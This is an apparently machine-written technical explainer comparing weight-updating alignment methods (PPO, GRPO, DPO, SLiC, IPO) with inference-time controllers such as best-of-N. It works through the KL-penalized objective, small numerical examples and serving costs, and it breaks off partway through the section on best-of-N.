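# Updating a Language Model's Weights or Steering It at Inference: Serving Cost, Adjustable Rewards and the Limits of a Frozen Model

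## The two approaches and what each one changes

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running it picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

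π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training on large text collections makes this distribution resemble human writing in general. Developers usually want something narrower, such as responses that are helpful, harmless, brief or correct. They define a reward r(x,y), a number that scores each complete response y to a prompt x, and push the policy towards responses with high rewards.

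A weight-updating method trains the model on the reward, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. An inference-time controller leaves the weights frozen and adds a component that selects or reweights the model's output during generation. Both start from the same reference model, written π_ref, which is the model before alignment to the reward.

### The reward and the penalty for drift

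Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so the reward usually comes from a reward model, which learns to score responses from human or AI preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about these choices, in which response y₁ beats y₂ with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. A response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model, and the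 objective keeps the same form, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

Maximizing the reward alone would ruin the model. The best policy by that standard puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. An imperfect reward model adds another danger, since its scores are reliable only for text similar to what it learned from. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The charge depends on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

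KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref considers unlikely. The objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of drift from the reference model. A smaller β lets the reward move the policy further from that model, so 1/β measures steering strength. Steering too strongly leads to reward overoptimization, where a higher score no longer means a better response. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a summarization study in which human raters found the summaries better at first, then worse, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

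### The tilted distribution

This objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. For a fixed prompt, the objective written out in full is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · { r(x,y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] }

Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log { π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] }

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that over all responses it adds up to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing by Z(x) repairs that and defines a new policy:

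π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting it back gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_β is the single best policy. It is called the tilted distribution because it multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that rises exponentially with reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory of the mid-2000s and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

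A small case shows what the tilt does. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted probability | Revised reward | New tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | −1 | 0.01 |

The factors exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to Z = 1.75, and dividing by Z gives the tilted probabilities. The expected reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 with a drift of 0.25 nats from the reference model, so the objective is 0.56. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 but drift by 3.0 nats, for an objective of −1.0, which is worse than the 0.35 from leaving the reference model unchanged.

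Suppose the developer finds that response C contains an invented fact and lowers its reward to −1. A controller that uses the reward during generation will produce C in only about one in a hundred responses, starting with the next request. A model trained on the old reward keeps its old response probabilities, including about one in five for C, until someone retrains it. Under the revised reward, the outdated model averages 0.18, slightly less than the untuned reference model's 0.20 and well below the new optimum of 0.47.

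### Approximating it by training or during generation

The tilted distribution takes a minute to compute for three responses, but computing it for a real language model is infeasible because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. Both approaches approximate π_β without computing that sum.

Training adjusts a network's weights to find the policy closest to the tilted distribution π_β among those the network can represent. The objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_β), so raising it is the same as moving the network towards π_β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, prefers this reading to the usual description of training as maximizing reward. Once training ends, the network generates tokens in the ordinary way, without a reward model. Training losses that put the reward into the weights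 this way include proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO), sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) and identity preference optimization (IPO).

The match is looser in practice than in the algebra. PPO and related methods optimize approximations of the objective, and Dymetman notes that some recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Dymetman also argues that when a network cannot represent the target, lowering β tends to concentrate probability on a few correct answers instead of spreading it over all of them.

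A controller leaves π_ref unchanged and does the reweighting at inference. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) classifies these methods by where they intervene. Some draw several complete responses and select one by reward. The best known of these is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), its output need not follow the tilted distribution when N is finite. A softer variant picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Its output approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

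Other controllers adjust the probability of each next token. The reward is defined only for complete responses, so these controllers need a forecast of it. Suppose B and C in the example begin with the same token and A begins with a different one. The reference model gives the shared token a probability of 0.30. The correct adjustment is to multiply this by the average of exp(r/β) over the possible continuations, which is 3.50 under the original rewards. The result is 1.05, compared with 0.70 for A's first token. After normalization these become 60% and 40%, and the tilted distribution also gives B and C a combined 60%. Repeating the step at the next token divides that 60% between B and C in the right proportion.

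*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) explains that with exact forecasts of this kind, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the response. Real controllers cannot get exact forecasts, so they rely on estimates, for instance from a prefix scorer, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Golowich and colleagues prove that when these estimates may be off by a constant factor, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows almost with the square of the length.

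Korbak and colleagues treat choosing the shared target and approximating it as separate problems, either of which can go wrong on its own. If the reward does not match what people want, switching between training and a controller will not help.

### Four things a developer may want to change

"Changing the reward" covers several different requests, and a method that handles one easily may fail at another.

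The mildest change is to adjust the strength of the reward without changing the reward itself. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 in the example changes the tilted probabilities to 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. A controller can adjust β at inference, while a trained model's β is fixed by its training run. Liu and colleagues found a way to approximate a different β after training. They run the trained model and the reference model side by side and mix their logits, the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities, in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. The mixture approximates a model trained with β/λ. Running both models doubles decoding time and memory.

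A developer may also keep several known rewards, say for helpfulness and for brevity, and change the weights w that set how much each counts in the total w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove that a reward's influence on the choice between candidate continuations is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores, so a reward with widely scattered scores can dominate despite a small weight. Their controller therefore rescales each reward across the candidates before adding them up. It switches to new weights in 0.05 milliseconds, but that doesn't include the time to score seven candidates with three scorers at every step of a response.

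Switching to an entirely new reward can require some training, even though the large model stays frozen. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, list quick adaptation by swapping the reward among the main practical advantages of working at inference time. A controller that scores whole responses can make the swap as soon as a reward model exists, but one that scores unfinished text first needs a scorer suited to the new reward. The scorers in Swiss-Knife are adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the frozen model, and developers have to train each one with DPO.

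Finally, the underlying model may change, for example when a developer moves to a newer release. Alignment stored in the old weights does not transfer, so training has to run again on the new ones. A controller might carry over, but its target and forecasts would change, because π_ref is part of the tilted distribution. In the example, the correction of 3.50 for the shared first token assumes a model that continues to B five times as often as to C. If the model continued to each equally often, the correct figure would be 5.05. How well an old scorer works on a new model therefore has to be tested by experiment.

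### What it costs to serve

Training costs arise once per revision, while serving costs recur with every request. There are three kinds of serving cost, and they do not always rise together.

Best-of-8 requires more computation per response because it generates eight responses, scores all eight and delivers one. Computation largely determines throughput, the amount of work the same hardware completes in a given time. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) measures throughput in tokens per second, which suits ordinary serving but overstates a controller's useful output because it includes rejected tokens. Counting delivered responses is fairer here.

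Latency is the time a user waits. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it grows with the length of the response and the size of the model, because tokens are generated one after another. Generating eight responses in parallel takes eight times the computation but, on hardware with spare capacity, far less than eight times as long. The wait for the first word increases more, because best-of-N can show nothing until every candidate is complete. This is a serious drawback for long responses such as essays.

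Memory has to hold the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for each response in progress. *Stream2LLM* (2026) puts this cache at about 4 GB per request for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, at a length of 32,000 tokens. When each request takes more memory, the hardware can process fewer requests together, which lowers throughput. Controllers need more memory because each parallel candidate has its own cache, and often because a second model's weights must be loaded too. Using adapters on one shared model, as in Swiss-Knife, keeps these extra weights small.

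### The trade-off as first stated

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) sort alignment methods by how they behave in deployment. Methods that update the weights, such as PPO, DPO, SLiC and IPO, are what they call generator improvement, and these are "efficient for inference but offer little configurability on the reward". Inference-time add-ons, such as best-of-N or a prefix scorer, are separate from the base model, which stays frozen, so the reward can be configured at the time of use.

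Karmakar and colleagues drew much the same distinction two years later, based on where the desired behaviour is specified. It can be specified in the weights, where every revision requires another round of fine-tuning, or in an external scorer that anyone can edit while the system runs. But their classification also includes trained models that take the desired attributes as part of the prompt, which allows some adjustment within a range fixed by training. Golowich and colleagues study the opposite mixture, test-time training, which updates the weights during inference for a single problem. These methods suggest that the two categories of Mudgal and colleagues are the ends of a spectrum, and that efficiency and configurability may be less strictly opposed than their wording implies. The cases in the following sections test the trade-off against the four kinds of change and the three serving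 costs.

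## PPO, DPO, SLiC and IPO, which put the reward into the weights

Mudgal and colleagues group PPO, DPO, SLiC and IPO together as methods that update a model's weights, but the four don't all train on the same kind of data. PPO needs a reward model and new responses from the model being trained throughout training, while the other three can use a stored set of response pairs with the better response marked. This difference largely determines what a developer has to repeat when the reward changes.

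### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO as a general reinforcement learning method, with a continuous control problem among its examples. When PPO is applied to a language model, each training cycle generates responses, scores them, subtracts the KL penalty, estimates which tokens helped, and updates the weights.

The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. The KL penalty then enters as a charge on every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the standard form, in which y_<t stands for the tokens before position t:

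β · log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

The per-token penalties for a response add up to β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and the average of that sum over the policy's responses is β times the KL divergence. Tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model reduce the reward, and those that are less likely increase it.

In the three-response example, this process stops at the tilted distribution. There, C's probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.21, so with β at 1 its penalty is log(0.21/0.05), or about 1.44, which reduces its reward of 2 to 0.56. Response A has a reward of 0, but it has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and raises its penalized reward to 0.56. B's penalized reward is also 0.56. Because all three are equal, moving probability from one response to another gains nothing.

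The reward model scores only the complete response, so PPO uses a value model to estimate how much credit each token deserves. This second network predicts the final penalized reward from an unfinished response. If the prediction rises from 0.8 to 1.1 when a token is added, the rise of 0.3 is credited to that token. Generalized advantage estimation combines the change at each token with the changes at later tokens, giving the later ones steadily less weight. The result is the token's advantage, Â_t, which is positive if the response went better than expected from that point on. The value model predicts much the same thing as an inference-time controller's prefix scorer, but PPO uses it only during training.

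The update itself compares the new policy with π_old, the policy that generated the batch. With ρ_t for the ratio π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t), PPO maximizes the average of

min { ρ_t · Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t }

where the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with probability 0.10 has a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, and any further rise brings no gain in this round. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of the good token has slipped to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the objective still pulls the token back up. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a cheap approximation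 to a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the previous policy in each round, but the policy can still move far from the reference model over many rounds. The KL penalty discourages this because it grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model.

PPO takes a lot of memory. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) lists four models in a typical PPO run: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. Each step updates the policy and the value model. If all four are the same size, their weights take four times the memory of the policy alone. For models with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 56 GB before counting gradients and other working data. Generation also slows training, because each update changes the policy and the next batch of responses can't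 begin until the update is finished.

### GRPO, which drops the value model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, has become a common replacement for standard PPO. It keeps the clipped update and gets rid of the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, scores them, and computes each response's advantage from the group:

Â = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

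GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question 64 times, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, and an automatic checker gives 1 to the 16 correct answers and 0 to the rest. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives tokens in correct answers an advantage of 1.73 and tokens in wrong answers −0.58. If all 64 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. Like a controller, GRPO therefore depends on coverage, meaning that the model must already produce a good answer now and then.

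GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. It estimates the divergence at each token as q − log q − 1, where q is π_ref/π for that token. This estimate is never negative and its average under the policy equals the KL divergence, whereas the log ratio alone can be negative for a single token.

GRPO saves one full set of model weights, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). That leaves the policy and the reference model, plus a reward model where no automatic checker is available. However, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt. DeepSeek also used GRPO for a much larger general model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

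### DPO

DPO removes the reward model and the sampling loop as well. Rafailov and colleagues start from the tilted distribution and solve it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β · log [π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still infeasible to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in rewards that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Write y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one, and h for the margin that the policy has gained over the reference model:

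h = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

For the tilted distribution, the probability that an annotator prefers y_w is then σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). DPO treats the network being trained as if it were the tilted distribution and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Its loss on one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(βh)

In the running example, B scores one point more than A, so annotators prefer B 73% of the time. Over many such comparisons, the loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.73, which means βh = 1. With β = 1, the ratio of B's probability to A's becomes (0.25/0.70) · e, or 0.97. DPO therefore produces the same ratio as the tilted probabilities, 0.39 for B and 0.40 for A, without computing a reward.

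The gradient of this loss raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight proportional to σ(−βh). The weight starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model still orders wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well on summarization and dialogue.

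PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution, the tilted distribution π_β, but they approximate it differently when the network cannot represent it exactly. PPO's objective minimizes KL(π ‖ π_β), as the algebra for the tilted distribution implies. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO corresponds to minimizing KL(π_β ‖ π) instead. PPO's direction heavily penalizes putting probability on responses that are unlikely under π_β, so a limited network concentrates on the main peaks of π_β. DPO's direction penalizes missing any response that is likely under π_β, so a limited network spreads its probability widely, including over poor responses between the peaks.

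### SLiC

Sequence likelihood calibration predates DPO. Its earlier version ranked responses by their similarity to a reference text, and Zhao and colleagues replaced that ranking with human preferences. Their loss is

L_SLiC = max { 0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) } − λ · log π(y_target|x)

The first part of SLiC's loss is a hinge term that raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the other's and falls to zero once the gap reaches δ. The second part is a regularizer that rewards the model for assigning high probability to a target text, which can be a human-written summary from the original fine-tuning data or the best of the model's own samples. The regularizer keeps the model near its starting point without requiring a second copy of the weights.

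SLiC's formula contains neither β nor π_ref. The hinge uses the policy's own probabilities for the two responses, regardless of the reference model's, and δ and λ together set the strength of the steering. SLiC therefore doesn't target the tilted distribution, although it serves the same purpose.

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of SLiC on summaries of Reddit posts. The direct version trains on existing human comparisons. The sample-and-rank version generates eight summaries per post with the starting model, has a separately trained ranking model compare them in a tournament, and trains on the resulting pairs. As judged by the ranking model, the starting model beat the human-written summaries 45% of the time, the direct version 83% and sample-and-rank 86%. The direct version was less stable. Its summaries kept getting longer during training, perhaps because other models had written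 the summaries it trained on.

Human raters preferred summaries from a sample-and-rank SLiC model with 770 million parameters over those from a PPO model with six billion 66% of the time. This somewhat overstates SLiC's advantage, because its summaries were longer and its ranking model had 11 billion parameters, against six billion for the PPO model's reward model. When the researchers compared summaries of similar length, the two methods performed about equally well, which is still a good result for a SLiC model one-eighth the size.

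### IPO and the pair whose winner never loses

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPO to fix a weakness in DPO. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by β still leaves it infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect on the pair, and the optimal policy never produces the losing response, however large β is.

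Unanimous pairs are common in small samples. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, it will win all three of three independent comparisons about half the time, and a pair with a single label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues think unanimous pairs affect PPO less because its reward model never fits the data perfectly, which keeps the scores finite.

IPO replaces the unbounded reward with a bounded quantity, the probability that a response beats another one drawn at random. Suppose there are only two responses, the random draw picks each half the time, and the winner always wins. The winner beats the random draw with probability 3/4, counting a match against itself as even, and the loser does so with probability 1/4. The difference is 1/2. Dividing by β, as in the tilted distribution, gives the margin that the policy should reach, and the loss penalizes the squared distance from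 it:

L_IPO = { h − 1/(2β) }²

If the reference model assigns both responses equal probability, IPO gives the preferred response a final probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% for β = 10, 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1. Under DPO, the probability approaches 100% for all three values of β.

The next table follows such a pair through training, with β = 0.1 for DPO and IPO and δ = 1 for SLiC. It omits SLiC's regularizer. The last three columns show how strongly each loss widens the margin, as a percentage of its strength at the start.

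| Margin h | Winner's share of the pair's probability | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 90% | 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 76% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 54% | 0 | −100% |

DPO still pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart at more than half its original strength when the rejected response's share of the pair's probability has fallen to one in twenty thousand. SLiC's hinge loss stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. IPO targets a margin of 5 and pulls the model back if it goes further.

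*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it exaggerates small differences in quality and plays down large ones. The target is also relative to the reference model, which in the running example gives A fourteen times the probability of C. If annotators always preferred C to A, IPO with β = 1 would reduce this ratio only to about 8.5, so the policy would still produce the rejected response far more often. SLiC's hinge would push until C was 2.7 times as likely as A.

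*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes how adding a consistent preference to IPO's training data can shrink the margin between the best and worst responses. Suppose the data contain one win for response 3 over response 2 and one for 2 over 1. With β = 0.1, IPO sets each margin to 5, so the margin between 3 and 1 is 10. If we add a win for 3 over 1, IPO's target for that pair is also 5, and minimizing the total loss reduces the margin between 3 and 1 from 10 to 6.7.

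In the original IPO paper, Azar and colleagues argue for the method mathematically and support the argument with experiments on problems with three or four possible responses. They left tests on language models to later work.

### Where the missing probability goes

DPO and IPO share another weakness because the margin h only compares two responses with each other. If the probabilities of both fall by a factor of a hundred, h stays the same and so does the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that these losses control the ratio of the two responses' probabilities without keeping either one close to its value under the reference model. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't restrict which ones.

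In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) turned this into a small counterexample with three possible responses. The data contain a single comparison, in which response 1 beats response 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

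The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever response 2 has zero probability, regardless of how the other two responses split the probability. One such solution gives 0.9 to response 3, which the reference model never produces and no annotator has seen. PPO can't reach this solution because the KL penalty on response 3 would be infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO can't find every policy that does so.

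The example shows that DPO's loss allows a bad solution, but training might not reach it, because DPO starts from the reference model and many of the other minimizers are harmless. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of some responses missing from the preference data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept their probabilities low.

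The table compares the methods on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters for dialogue and safety, and on Code Llama with 34 billion for programming. Iterated DPO generates new responses with the latest model, labels them and trains again.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
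| Helpfulness on the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| CodeContests programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The DPO model scored zero because it wrote meaningless code after one pass through the data. Part of the explanation is that PPO's reward came from running the model's own programs against test cases, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. DPO's results on the safety test also depended heavily on its data. Its share of safe responses was 55% at first, 72% after the researchers fine-tuned the reference model on safe responses from the same dataset, and 96% after they also removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

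These 2024 results reversed the earlier finding of Rafailov and colleagues that DPO was at least as good as PPO. Neither comparison settles how the methods rank on current models. The more durable lesson is that it matters where the training responses come from. *DeepSeekMath* tests this more cleanly by comparing two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on correct answers only. One version took its answers from the starting model, and the other took them from the model as it changed during training. They performed about equally at first, but the version with fresh answers later did clearly better.

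PPO needed careful tuning to outperform other methods. Xu and colleagues found that PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced Code Llama's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought the rate back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A team that reruns PPO for a new reward can't assume that the old settings will work.

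### The choice of pairs changes the answer

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give a precise account of how the sampled pairs determine the result. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, and let p(y beats μ) be the probability that y wins against a response drawn from it. The optimal IPO policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp [ p(y beats μ) / β ]

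This is a tilted distribution in which the average win rate against the sampled responses replaces the reward. Changing the sample changes the win rates, even if the annotators' opinions stay the same.

Suppose response P beats both Q and R in 55% of comparisons, while Q beats R in 95%. If the sample contains all three equally often, P's average win rate is 53% and Q's is 63%, because Q beats R so often. IPO then ranks Q first if the reference model treats the three alike. P ranks first only if R makes up less than one-ninth of the sample.

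Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution avoids this problem for all possible preferences, though whenever the preferences have a majority favourite, some distribution puts that response first. IPO does preserve the order when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C at least as strongly as A is to B or B is to C. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model have this property. The sampling distribution can still change the margins between responses, and under a further condition, sampling highly ranked responses more often makes the policy favour them more strongly.

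The analysis extends to DPO. When the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, one set of scores matches every pair, so DPO has the same optimum for any sample that covers all the responses. Real preferences rarely fit so well, and DPO's optimum is then a compromise that gives the most weight to the pairs sampled most often.

Even with a perfect fit, sampling affects how fast DPO trains. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that with uniform sampling and exact gradients, the upper bound on DPO's error falls to 0.588 of its previous value at each step. Mixing in pairs that contrast likely winners with likely losers makes convergence quadratic, so near the solution each new error is roughly proportional to the square of the last. A practical version improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on a safety dataset.

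The 2024 experiments suggested generating fresh pairs with the latest policy as a remedy, but repeating this many times has risks. Chen and colleagues model a loop in which each new policy supplies some of the next round's pairs and also becomes part of the next reference model. Let s be the share of sampled responses that comes from the current policy, and a the weight of that policy in the new reference model. With strongly transitive preferences, the policy becomes more concentrated on a single response as s / [β(1 − a)] increases. If a equals 1, it eventually gives that response all the probability. When preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can oscillate indefinitely.

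They checked this on preferences derived from HelpSteer, NVIDIA's dataset of scored responses, using 118 circular cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones with four responses each. Oscillation and collapse both became stronger, as predicted. The experiment iterated the update formula on these small cases and did not train a language model, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how many rounds a real system would last.

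### What has to be redone when the reward changes

A new reward requires new training under all of these methods, but they differ in how much earlier work remains usable.

| Method | New material needed | What training repeats | What can remain in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A new reward model or checker | Sampling, scoring, and training of the policy and value model | Prompts and reference model |
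| GRPO | A new reward model or checker | Sampling, scoring and training of the policy | Prompts and reference model |
| DPO and IPO | New labels on the old pairs, or new pairs | Training of the policy | Old responses, if they differ in the quality that now matters |
| SLiC, direct | New labels on the old pairs, or new pairs | Training of the policy | As for DPO and IPO |
| SLiC, sample-and-rank | A new ranking model | Ranking and training of the policy | The stored samples from the starting model |

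The methods that learn from pairs do better in the last column. PPO's old responses came from policies that existed only briefly during training, so they are of little use for a new run. SLiC's samples came from a fixed starting model, so they remain valid, and a new ranking model can process them all in parallel. But if a developer starts to care about invented facts and neither response in a stored pair contains any, relabelling that pair provides no information about them. The analysis by Chen and colleagues also raises the concern that pairs collected for one purpose may give the wrong weight to the comparisons that matter for another.

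Changing the weights of known rewards is easier. PPO can keep its reward models and combine their scores with the new weights, though it still has to sample and train again. For DPO, SLiC and IPO, some preference labels will flip. For example, if one response scores a point higher than its rival on helpfulness and two points lower on brevity, it wins by 0.1 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but loses by 0.2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A developer who stored separate scores for helpfulness and brevity can relabel such pairs automatically, but one who recorded only an overall preference has to ask the annotators again.

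β is part of the loss, so the developer has to choose it before training begins. Changing it exactly requires another training run but no new labels, though the logit mixing of Liu and colleagues can approximate the change. SLiC uses δ and λ instead of β, and the developer has to choose these before training too.

When the base model changes, PPO and GRPO automatically sample from the new one, but stored preference pairs may contain responses that it would rarely write. This kind of mismatch hurt DPO in experiments by Xu and colleagues.

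It is tempting to save effort by continuing from the aligned model instead of returning to the original one. This is safe as a starting point for the weights, but using the aligned model as the new reference would preserve the old reward. Tilting a policy by r and then by r′ gives

π_ref(y|x) · exp { [r(x,y) + r′(x,y)] / β } / Z′(x)

where Z′(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two rewards accumulate. In the running example, once the developer has lowered C's reward to −1, a second round of this kind leaves C with a probability of 5%, against 1% for a fresh run from the original reference model. An iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does reset the reference model to the latest policy whenever it updates the reward model. That makes sense when the new reward model is a more accurate version of the old one, and much less when the developer has changed their mind.

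### Serving the trained model

After training with PPO, GRPO, DPO, SLiC or IPO, the serving software needs only the policy. Each request takes one ordinary generation, with the same memory and time per token as the model before alignment, so the choice of method doesn't directly affect the serving cost.

Training can also affect serving cost indirectly by changing the length of responses. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the starting model's summaries averaged 24 words. After SLiC training, they averaged 37 to 41 words, depending on the version, which is at least 50% more. The PPO model's summaries averaged 33 words, compared with 25 for its own starting model.

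The compute a trained model saves on each request has to make up for the compute used to train it. The PPO run in that comparison generated about a million responses during training. Best-of-8 generates seven more responses per request than a trained model does, so it would generate a million extra responses after about 143,000 requests. This count leaves out weight updates, which add considerably to the compute used in training, and scoring, which adds compute to both methods. A busy service can reach that number of requests quickly, but one that revises its reward every week has to train again each time.

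## Best-of-N sampling and BOND, which trains a model to imitate it

A developer who revises the reward every week can avoid weekly training runs by using best-of-N, the simplest inference-time controller, but must generate N responses for each one served. Best-of-N uses the reward only to select among finished responses, so the developer can switch to a new reward immediately.

Best-of-N therefore handles all four kinds of change without training the language model. Raising N strengthens the steering, and the developer can choose a different N for every request. New reward weights change only the total score used to rank the candidates. A new reward model can even rescore candidates from earlier requests. If the developer switches to a newer language model, the old reward model can still score its responses, though perhaps less reliably if they differ from the text it was trained on.

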